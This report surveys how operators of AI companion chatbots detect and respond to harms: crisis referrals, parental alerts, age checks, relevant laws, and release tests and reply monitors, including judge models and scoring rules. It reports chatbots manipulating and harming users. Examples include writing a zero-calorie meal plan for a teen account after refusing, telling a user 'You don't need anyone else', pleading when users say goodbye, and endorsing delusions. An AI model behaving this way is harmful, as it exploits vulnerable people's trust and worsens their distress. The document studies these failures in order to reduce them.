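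All three designs were also developed on English data. Phang and colleagues discarded conversations in other languages, Moore and colleagues left out logs that were not in English, and Nguyen and colleagues' donors were English speakers. The instructions are easy to translate, but the false-alarm rate may change in another language. In the example with one million users, a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 1% would cut precision from 12% to about 6%. An operator would need a separate set of human labels for each language the detector covers.

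Slow change, such as mentioning fewer friends each month, doesn't show up in a window of three or ten messages. The operator has to compare results across weeks, and errors in individual labels can hide a real change. Suppose a user sends 300 messages a week and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It will raise about 15 false alarms a week, and that number will often differ by about five from one week to the next by chance. If messages showing real dependence rose from three a week to nine, a detector with 78% recall would raise about five more alarms, which the operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

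## What operators do when a signal appears

Most alarms for a rare signal are false, so an operator has to consider how each response would affect someone who doesn't need it. A user who was quoting a song lyric can ignore a crisis-line message but not a police visit. Software therefore handles the milder responses below by itself, while people usually check a case before taking the stronger ones.

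| Response | Trigger | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | The model recognises distress or a forbidden topic | The user gets a more careful answer or a refusal |
| Break reminder | A long session | The user gets a notice suggesting a pause |
| Crisis-line message | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user gets a helpline's contact details |
| Transfer to a more careful model | An emotional or sensitive message | The user gets replies from a different model |
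| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of serious self-harm, confirmed by a reviewer | One adult gets a short warning without the chat |
| Human review | An automatic flag | Trained staff assess the situation |
| Call to emergency services | Reviewers think a teenager is in danger and can't reach the parents | Police or other services get a report |
| Suspension | A serious breach of the rules, such as planning violence | The user loses access, and a linked parent may get a notice |

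ChatGPT uses all eight. Character.AI introduced a crisis-line message in October 2024 and a notice after an hour of continuous chat that December. In 2025 it added weekly emails that tell parents how long a teenager spends on the app and with which characters, but signs of danger don't trigger them. Replika accepts only adults, so it has no linked parents to alert.

### Responses inside the chat

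OpenAI announced in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies to sensitive messages by 65% to 80%. The figure does not measure what happened to the people who read the replies.

A later test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers on 18 August 2026. Testers sent the same prompts to the same kinds of accounts in both periods, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch it left out more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary, and some other protections had got worse.

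A warning also does little good if the chatbot still gives a dangerous answer. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes a test of accounts registered to 13-year-olds in which ChatGPT said it could not write menus for extreme calorie limits, then wrote hypothetical ones, including one for a zero-calorie day. The testers counted such answers as harmful.

The Irish messaging service spunout has seen more young people contact it on a chatbot's advice, and it finds them more distressed and slower to calm down than others (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). Chatbots may be referring only the most distressed users or referring people too late, but the helpline can't tell which without knowing what happened in the chat.

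ChatGPT passes emotional requests to more restrictive models through what The Decoder calls a "safety router". The best evidence for this approach comes from *DelusionEval*, in which GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o when given the same conversations. Switching models can therefore change the next reply a user gets, if the operator picks the right model. The test did not show whether users calmed down or left for another app.

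Break reminders have even less evidence behind them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* promises teenagers more frequent reminders during long sessions, but nobody seems to have published a trial of whether they reduce use or improve sleep. Reminders triggered by long sessions also miss many heavy users. Someone who opens an app 30 times a day for ten minutes each time spends five hours on it without having a long session.

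### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive safety notifications, but cannot read the chats. Software looks for signs that the teenager may hurt themselves, and a small team of reviewers decides whether to contact the parent. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was adding notifications about eating disorders. If no parent has linked an account, OpenAI's software may still recognise that the user is a teenager and apply other protections, but Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* points out that there is nobody to alert.

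Adult ChatGPT users can nominate one person as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says that when the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then assess the situation and, if they share the concern, the contact gets a brief notice. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

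In the most widely reported test of the parental alerts, two of four linked parents received no warning. The test comes from *Safety Not Found*, a report that the Center for Countering Digital Harm (called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year) released in November 2026. Brinsa and several news outlets also described it.

Its researchers linked four teenage accounts to parents' accounts, one pair each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They waited at least a day before asking about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parents each got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish parent later got a second alert, which warned that ChatGPT would temporarily pause the teenager's account. The researchers checked the American and Canadian parents' accounts for at least five days after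 the test and found no alerts.

The group's own summary, carried by Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". Half of the parents did get a warning, so this can only be true if each harmful topic or question counts as a case. With only four pairs, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. No parent was alerted to the eating-disorder questions, which is a more direct failure because OpenAI had said it would send such alerts but had made no similar promise about drugs.

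The Youth AI Safety Institute got worse results with more than a dozen newly linked accounts, on which its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that one tester wrote about needing a plan for suicide and others continued such conversations for an hour. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, so the institute suggests that the system depends more on a user's history than on the severity of a message.

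The British and Irish alerts are hard to reconcile with that theory. OpenAI's alternative explanation is that a new link takes several hours to become active, according to Song (2026) in the Korean outlet Wikitree. This would fit the lack of alerts from the institute's accounts and the two alerts that followed a day's wait, but not the lack of alerts in the United States and Canada. Testers could settle this by repeating the same conversation an hour, a day and a month after linking. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried may wrongly believe that the alerts already work.

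Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent parents two alerts across 450 prompts in the institute's test. The other 448 prompts cannot all be counted as misses, because nobody would want a separate alert for every message in a crisis. A fairer measure would be the share of dangerous situations in which the parent got at least one alert in time to act.

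### Review, emergency services and suspension

Outsiders know little about how well human reviewers assess conversations. When no alert arrives, outsiders cannot tell whether the software missed the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided against an alert. A reviewer may also have guessed that 30 prepared questions came from a tester.

Users can report dangerous replies, but this only helps if someone reads the reports. OpenAI did not respond to 95% of the reports in a 2025 test described in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

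According to the security company Bitdefender, OpenAI may contact the police if reviewers think a teenager is in danger and cannot reach the parents. Bitdefender says it is unclear how this works outside the United States. There are no public figures on how many calls OpenAI has made or how they ended. Without these figures, nobody can compare the lives the calls may save with the harm from sending police to people who were not in danger.

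Suspending an account takes away a dangerous tool, but it also stops the operator from seeing what the user does next. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI banned the attacker's account and did not tell the authorities. Since July 2026 it has notified parents with linked accounts when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). This at least alerts someone who can still talk to the teenager, but it doesn't cover adult users.

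### How operators check ages

Many of these responses work only if the operator knows who is a child. A birth date entered at sign-up is easy to falsify, so some operators also estimate age from other clues. ChatGPT's software bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when the user is active, usage patterns, topics and the user's stated age. Other programs estimate age from a selfie. In an identity check, the user submits an official document, often with a selfie to show that it is theirs.

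The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age estimation with accounts registered to adults. Over many days, no account switched to the teenage mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The software may require more evidence than one statement, since an adult might claim to be 13 in fiction or as a joke, but a plain statement of age is about the clearest evidence a conversation can provide.

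In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program for estimating age from a face was wrong by 3.1 years on average on a set of visa photographs. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 22% of 15-year-olds would pass as 18 or older, and about 30% of 20-year-olds would fail. If an operator instead required an estimated age of at least 25, only about 0.5% of 15-year-olds would pass, but 90% of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age another way.

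The share of minors on a platform also affects what proportion of flagged users are adults. Suppose an age estimator correctly flags 80% of minors and wrongly flags 2% of adults. If 10% of users are minors, it flags 80 minors and 18 adults in every 1,000 users. On an adult app where 1% of users are minors, it flags 8 minors and about 20 adults, so most of the people sent for an identity check are adults.

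Identity checks make fewer mistakes about age, but they shut out people without documents and create another sensitive record that could leak. They also can't show who is using the phone a week later.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed the feature by 25 November, leaving them with more restricted activities such as interactive stories. The company uses its own age-estimation model along with outside services that check selfies or documents. The ban prevents more harm than a better filter could, but only among children the company identifies as under 18. Nobody outside the company knows how many children have signed up as adults or moved to an app with weaker safeguards.

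Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika in February 2023, partly because the app did not check users' ages. When the authority fined the developer €5 million in 2025, it found that the age checks added since the restriction were still deficient.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243 and New York's companion law are the main American statutes in force. The table lists the duties they impose and the transparency rule in the European Union's AI Act.

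| Rule | Operators must detect | Operators must disclose | Operators must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, from 1 January 2026 | Users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; how the crisis protocol works; that companions may not suit some minors | Crisis referrals and protocols, every year from 1 July 2027 |
| New York General Business Law, Article 47, from 5 November 2025 | Users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | That the user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | Nothing |
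| EU AI Act, Article 50, from 2 August 2026 | Nothing about the user's state | That the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Nothing about crises |

SB 243 covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so a general assistant that someone treats as a friend could well be covered. The operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever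 is greater.

New York's definition is narrower and covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a conversation about personal matters. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate for the detector. New York requires "reasonable efforts", and California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't name any. An operator could therefore have the required protocol and still miss most disclosures. California also doesn't define when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so an operator may have fewer duties if it avoids looking for signs of age.

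The required reports will also be hard to interpret. A company that issued 50,000 crisis referrals may have many distressed users, a sensitive detector or a large user base. SB 243 doesn't require the number of users, the share of mistaken referrals or any follow-up. It also doesn't require an alert to a parent or a human review. Neither state law requires operators to detect delusions, dependence or pressure to stay.

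Washington and Oregon passed laws on AI companions in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's law restricts manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required age checks for companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, though a regulator would have to prove the harm. In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules that would require a person to take over when a user states an intention to die, and would forbid companions from obstructing users who want to leave.

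### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The order went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Replika's developer. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and use what people write in chats.

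The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. That would not be unusual, since it ordered similar information from social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The companies' answers could fill many of the gaps in the public evidence, particularly about tests they have run on their own users.

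The FTC began a separate investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, covering wider risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). By mid-October the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). This investigation is not a result of the companion inquiry.

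### Objections to the responses

Reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little, because most users already know this and, as Freire and colleagues argue, may respond to it as a mind anyway. Character.AI's users also typically spend two hours a day on the app, so many would never reach a notice due after three hours of continuous chat. When a chatbot claims to be conscious in every tenth message, stopping those claims would do more than showing a banner every three hours, even for the few users who have come to believe that their companion is alive. Defenders of the notice can still argue that it costs almost nothing and matters most to those users.

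Alerts can endanger children who have an abusive parent or have confided something their parent would punish. OpenAI limits what its alerts contain, but learning that the child has been talking to someone may be enough to provoke a violent parent. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but The Decoder reports that the parent is then notified. Alerts may also discourage young people from disclosing problems. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites a study in which 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

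The same figure also supports alerts, because some of these young people may reveal a crisis only to the chatbot. Operators could reduce the danger by letting teenagers nominate another adult in advance, as adult users already can. Reviewers could also look for signs of abuse before contacting a parent, and contact a child-protection service instead if they find any. This would require more staff and knowledge of local services, which is reasonable to expect of a company that invites children to confide in its product.

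An abrupt refusal can feel like abandonment, especially if a companion that was affectionate a moment ago switches to a standard message and a phone number. Do and colleagues found more suicidal expression in user forums after operators made changes that severely disrupted users' relationships with their companions than after milder changes, though the finding rests on few cases. Staying in character would be worse, but the chatbot can drop the character and refuse the dangerous request while still responding to the person. It can acknowledge what they wrote, ask whether they are safe, explain what will happen next and keep replying while they contact someone. Operators could compare this approach with the standard message in a randomised trial, measuring how many people open the helpline link and how they feel the next day.

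## A monitoring system for the whole list

No single detector can cover all eight harms. A suicide plan may appear in one message, dependence builds over months, and a data leak leaves no trace in the chat. The table lists the most useful signals of each harm and the gaps in the published tools.

| Harm | Best chatbot-side signal | Best user-side signal | Level | Tested detector? | What remains unseen |
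|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm and violence | Encourages it or helps with it | States an intention or plan | Message | Yes, for explicit statements | Hints, and what happens after the user closes the app |
| Reinforced delusions | Confirms an implausible belief | Reports acting on the belief | Conversation | In part: for delusional content, but not for actions | Illness, and whether an odd claim is true |
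| Emotional dependence | Presents itself as the only one who understands | Lets it make important personal decisions | User over time | In part: for deference, but not for failed attempts to quit | Lost sleep, neglected work and hidden use |
| Lost human contact | Discourages seeing other people | Turns down plans to keep chatting | User over time | No | Time with other people, and enjoyment of it |
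| Manipulation at exit | Pleads, or holds back news, after a goodbye | Has to say goodbye again | Conversation | In part: for control and manipulation in general | Users who leave without a goodbye |
| Sexual content, abuse and risks to children | Continues after a refusal or a sign that the user is a child | Says "stop", or gives an age under 18 | Conversation | In part: for sexual misconduct in simulated chats | The user's real age |
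| Loss of the companion | Changes character after an update | Mourns the companion | Many users at once | In part: on examples from two conversations | Users who leave without complaining |
| Exposure of private chats | Promises secrecy | None that is reliable | Outside the chat | No | Leaks, sales and careless staff |

The last two rows depend mostly on checks outside the chat. An operator could cover most of the rest with tests before release, a check on each reply, a score for each conversation, a record of each user over time, voluntary questionnaires, and reports from families and clinicians. Researchers have built prototypes of the first three, but nobody seems to have published a test of all six together.

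### Tests before release

In a release test, one language model talks to the chatbot as a user described in writing, and a second model, the judge, labels the chatbot's replies. The simplest version sends the chatbot single messages. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in every model tested. But a single reply can't show how the chatbot will behave once a user has become attached.

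*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the Replika app itself, with its own persona and memory. The study used nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (a man who resents women over his lack of a partner). A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable descriptions. Each simulated user had 40 introductory exchanges with Replika, then acted out risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Another model scored every message for how well it fitted the persona, and messages that scored below 0.8 were regenerated.

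About 15% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful, compared with 36% on Character.AI. Most of Replika's harmful replies agreed sympathetically with something dangerous. When a persona stated an intention to do something risky, 66% of Replika's replies were harmful. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 47% of its replies were harmful in one about withdrawing from other people, where it wrote "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A test limited to explicit suicidal thoughts would have missed the harmful replies about withdrawal.

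These rates come from personas designed to provoke trouble, and the labels are uncertain. The judge's labels matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 sampled exchanges. If 15% of those exchanges were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have matched about 85%.

A release test should also include users who are not vulnerable, which helps to distinguish a chatbot that handles vulnerable people badly from one that behaves badly with everyone. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities and nine general assistants. The assistants' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Psychologically healthy users who made the same kinds of request got safer replies.

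Short tests miss many failures. In the *CompanionSafe* tests by Liao and colleagues, 16% of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe did so at the first reply and 44% did so after the third. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated 30-day relationships with users aged 3 to 29 and recommend tests of about 20 days. They tracked how many relationships kept an average safety score at or above that of day one. But a relationship that starts with the maximum score falls below that line after a single imperfect day, even if the chatbot is not getting worse. Their results support longer tests, but the 20-day figure may partly reflect this measure.

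Operators can also replay past conversations that went badly to a new model, as the *DelusionEval* researchers did.

### Choosing a judge

The choice of judge can change the result. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general assistants with simulated users who grew steadily more attached over up to 12 turns. Two language models acted as judges, scoring each reply from 0 (maintained a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforced the attachment) on seven signals, such as accepting the user's claim that the chatbot has feelings.

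The two judges ranked the eight assistants almost identically, but they disagreed on 10 of 24 tests of whether a user's growing attachment made a model's replies worse. One judge gave the lowest score to 52% of replies and the other to 9%. An operator that changed judges between releases could therefore report an improvement that never happened. It should score the old and new versions with the same judge.

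Using several judge models reduces the influence of any one. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a panel of three models that applied the *INTIMA* measures by majority vote. All three gave different answers in only about 1.6% of cases. People still need to check a sample of the ratings, although experts also disagree with one another. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge's ratings of single replies correlated with those of 27 clinicians at 0.49, while the clinicians' ratings correlated with one another at 0.41.

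### Checks on each reply

Once the product is in use, a second program can read each reply before the user sees it. Liao and colleagues trained such a program, CompanionGuard, on failures from their own tests. Each unsafe example ended with the chatbot's first bad reply, and the matching safe example stopped one reply earlier, which taught the program to recognise when a conversation goes wrong.

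Judging by the published scores, CompanionGuard caught 390 of 528 unsafe replies (74%) and wrongly flagged 89 of 329 safe ones (27%). The safe examples came from conversations that were about to go wrong, so the program should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary chats. It was good at finding controlling replies (F1 of 0.78), weaker on manipulation (0.46) and poor on disregard for the user (0.24). Its F1 for telling safe replies from unsafe ones fell from 0.77 on simulated chats to 0.59 on the real conversations collected by Ren and colleagues, although F1 also depends on the share of examples that are unsafe.

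With 27% false alarms, an operator could not simply block every flagged reply, but it could have the chatbot write another one. A false alarm would then delay the user by a second or two.

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, tested a check for one-sided attachment to a chatbot. After every message from either side, the check ran a language model five times on the conversation so far, and each run produced a vote on whether the conversation showed such attachment. They used 30 invented dialogues, of which ten showed attachment, ten had a sycophantic chatbot but no attachment, and ten had neither.

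| Votes needed to block | Attachment dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues wrongly blocked | Other dialogues wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three of five | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One of five | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the first row is limited evidence. There were no false alarms in 20 harmless dialogues, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%, and models from one family, Claude, wrote and judged all the dialogues. On a companion app, a check for attachment would also flag much of what customers are paying for. The voting method is more useful there than the definition, because an operator could apply it to narrower signals, such as pressure on a user who has said goodbye.

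The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every message. For 20 messages and five votes, it reads 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 messages. For 200 messages, it reads 100,500. Rath and colleagues suggest stopping at the first "no" when the rule requires all five votes to be "yes". An operator could also limit each reading to the latest messages and a short summary of the rest.

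### Scores for whole conversations

A conversation can get worse even if no single reply is bad enough to block. Singh and colleagues measured this by fitting a straight line through each conversation's scores. In the steepest case, Gemini 3 Flash's acceptance of human-like claims about itself rose by an average of 0.34 points per turn. At that rate, replies would go from neutral (1) to actively reinforcing (3) in about six turns. A live monitor could raise an alarm when the slope stays positive for several turns.

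*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents EmoGuard, a monitor that reads the conversation every three turns, looks for distress and distorted thinking, and advises the chatbot on how to respond while staying in character. The researchers tested it on two Character.AI characters, using simulated patients who completed a depression questionnaire before and after each conversation. With one character, a domineering chief executive, 9.4% of the simulated patients worsened by at least five points on the questionnaire's 27-point scale without EmoGuard, and none did with it.

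Elsewhere, the paper gives the rate without EmoGuard as 29.2% for the same character and chat style, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A language model filled in the questionnaires, so the result is a prediction of how patients might answer. Nobody has shown that EmoGuard makes a real person feel better.

### A running score for each user

Signs of dependence are individually weak, so an operator needs a way to add them up over time while letting old ones fade. A simple method is

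S(t) = λS(t−1) + Σ wᵢxᵢ(t).

S(t) is the user's score in week *t*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of last week's score that carries over. For each signal *i*, xᵢ(t) is 1 if the signal appeared that week and 0 if it didn't, and wᵢ is the number of points it adds. Each signal counts at most once a week so that users don't collect points just because they send more messages.

The rules that Sharma and colleagues gave their classifier are a reasonable guide to the weights. They told it not to treat long conversations, frequent use or the sharing of vulnerable feelings as evidence of dependence, and to give more weight to direct statements of dependence, failed attempts to manage without the AI and the rejection of other support.

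Suppose an operator sets λ at 0.7. It gives 1 point for late-night use on most nights, 2 for letting the chatbot make an important decision, 2 for a statement that no person understands the user as well as the chatbot does, 2 for pressure from the chatbot to stay, and 3 for cancelled plans. At 6 points the user gets an optional questionnaire, and at 12 a trained person reviews the case. These numbers, and the user below, are invented.

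| Week | What the monitor finds about "Maya" | New points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chats late on most nights | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Late nights; lets the chatbot decide whether she should leave her job | 3 | 0.7 × 1.0 + 3 = 3.7 |
| 3 | Nothing, while her sister is visiting | 0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | Late nights; another decision; the chatbot pleads when she says goodnight | 5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | Late nights; another decision; says no person understands her as well | 5 | 9.8 |
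| 6 | The same as week 5, and she cancels dinner with a friend to keep chatting | 8 | 14.8 |

Maya gets the questionnaire in week 4 and a review in week 6. The operator should stop the chatbot from pleading without waiting for either, since that reply is wrong whatever her score is. The review depends on detecting the cancelled dinner, and nobody has published a tested detector for that signal. Without that signal, her score in week 6 would be 11.8, just too low for a review.

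If a user gets the same points every week, the score approaches those points divided by 1 − λ. Someone who only chats late at night would never go above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, so heavy use alone would not trigger anything. But if the detectors misread a user's running joke as both deference and exclusivity every week, the score would climb towards 13.3 and pass 12 in the seventh week. The questionnaire, which this user would get in the second week, is a chance to correct the mistake.

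Nobody has shown which weights predict harm. An operator could estimate them by testing how well the signals predict users' questionnaire answers three months later, then checking the result on a separate group of users.

### Signals that cannot wait

A running score is unsuitable for responding to a suicidal statement. If a statement worth 5 points appeared in a user's first week, the user's score would be 5, too low to trigger even the questionnaire. Weekly updates could also delay the response by up to seven days.

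A stated plan for suicide or violence must trigger a response by itself, even if the user's previous months were calm. A sexual reply from the companion to a user who may be a child should also trigger one. The first response to a stated plan can still be mild, such as asking the user directly whether they are safe.

### Questionnaires and reports from outside

Questionnaires can provide some of the information missing from chat logs, including what happens to people who leave. In their year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues reached 108 people who had stopped using the app. An operator could tell from its own records only that these users had become inactive.

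Questionnaires should be optional and short, and no one should lose access to their companion because of an honest answer. People who are struggling may be less likely to respond, so an operator should not assume that people who don't respond are well.

Families and clinicians may notice that someone has stopped eating, lost a job or gone into hospital. Hopkins and colleagues propose an AI monitoring system modelled on the one for medicines, with incident tracking and public disclosure of harms. A useful report would include the product's name, the dates, what happened, and whether the user or family consents to an investigator reading the chats. The operator could add the model version, which the person reporting is unlikely to know.

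Like forum posts, such reports can't show how common a harm is, but they can reveal a harm that no detector was built to find, or a cluster of cases after one update. They should go to an outside body as well as the operator, since a company may be slow to investigate reports that could later be used against it in court.

### What monitoring costs the user

A record of someone's worst moments is valuable to a blackmailer, an insurer or a former partner. It can also be sold. Character.AI's proposed sale included the risk scores of flagged users.

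The running score helps somewhat here because it uses only last week's total and this week's signals, so the operator can delete its monitoring copies of the messages after scoring them. The operator may still need to keep some old chats as memories for the companion.

Monitoring can also make people less open. Suppose a detector finds 90% of suicidal disclosures, but 30% of the people who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts keep them private once they learn about it. The operator then finds 63% of the cases it could have found, fewer than with a detector that finds 70% and puts nobody off. The people who stop confiding also lose whatever comfort they got from it. Secret monitoring would avoid this only until someone revealed it. A better approach is to explain in plain words what the monitor looks for, who may read a chat and what happens next.

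False alarms also harm users. When a joke triggers a review, a stranger reads the user's private messages, and the user loses privacy even if the reviewer closes the case in a minute.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | Staff see totals for groups, without reading individual chats | It can't help the particular person at risk |
| Checks on the user's device | The monitor's results can stay on the phone | The operator still receives the chat if its servers write the replies |
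| Short retention | There is less to leak or sell | Reviewers can't re-examine an old alarm |
| Outside audit | Someone other than the operator judges the system | Auditors may need to see private chats |

Aggregate analysis can show that an update has made a chatbot clingier, but it can't help Maya. Questionnaires and running scores are easier to process on the user's device than reply checks, which need a large model that many phones can't run quickly. An operator could also run open models on its own machines, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The operator could still see the chats, but wouldn't have to share them with a second company.

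The best starting point seems to be keeping chat data only briefly and having an outside audit. Auditors can do much of their work with simulated accounts, which don't expose anyone's chats.

### An operator judging its own product

An operator that earns more from longer sessions has a financial reason not to find that long sessions hurt people. It could avoid that finding without falsifying anything. In the example, raising the review level from 12 to 15 would remove Maya from the list, and the operator could present the change as a way to reduce false alarms.

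Hopkins and colleagues describe developers' safety efforts as uneven, largely company-led and only partly transparent. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on OpenAI's own estimate of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

The operator should set its judge, weights and cutoffs before it sees the results, and publish any later change and the reason for it. The staff who choose the cutoffs should not have bonuses tied to the time users spend in the app. An auditor that the operator chooses and pays has a similar conflict of interest, so a regulator could appoint the auditor and bill the industry.

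### Looking for the cases it missed

An operator can easily check whether its alarms were correct, but missed cases are harder to find because nothing draws attention to them. To test for missed cases, auditors could run simulated accounts for several weeks, some showing known signs of danger and others imitating harmless heavy users, jokers and role-players. Reviewers should not know which accounts are simulated. The auditors would then record how many of the accounts showing signs of danger triggered an alarm, how long each alarm took and how many harmless accounts were flagged.

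Simulated accounts may be easier to recognise than real distress, so people also need to read a sample of real messages that the monitor did not flag. A purely random sample is inefficient for rare signals. If 0.05% of messages contain a suicidal disclosure and the detector finds 90% of them, only about one unflagged message in 20,000 contains a missed disclosure. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged messages would more likely than not find none. Reviewers should therefore read mostly messages that scored just below the cutoff, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

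Outside reports provide another check. If families and clinicians reported 40 serious cases and the monitor had already flagged 24 of those users, it would have caught 60% of the reported cases. The figure might not apply to people who live alone, whose cases are less likely to be reported and who may also talk to the chatbot differently.

Even a monitor that finds every case may not help anyone. To test whether the check-ins reduce gradual harms, the operator could give the check-ins to a randomly chosen half of its users and, six months later, compare the two halves' sleep, social contact and failed attempts to cut down their use.
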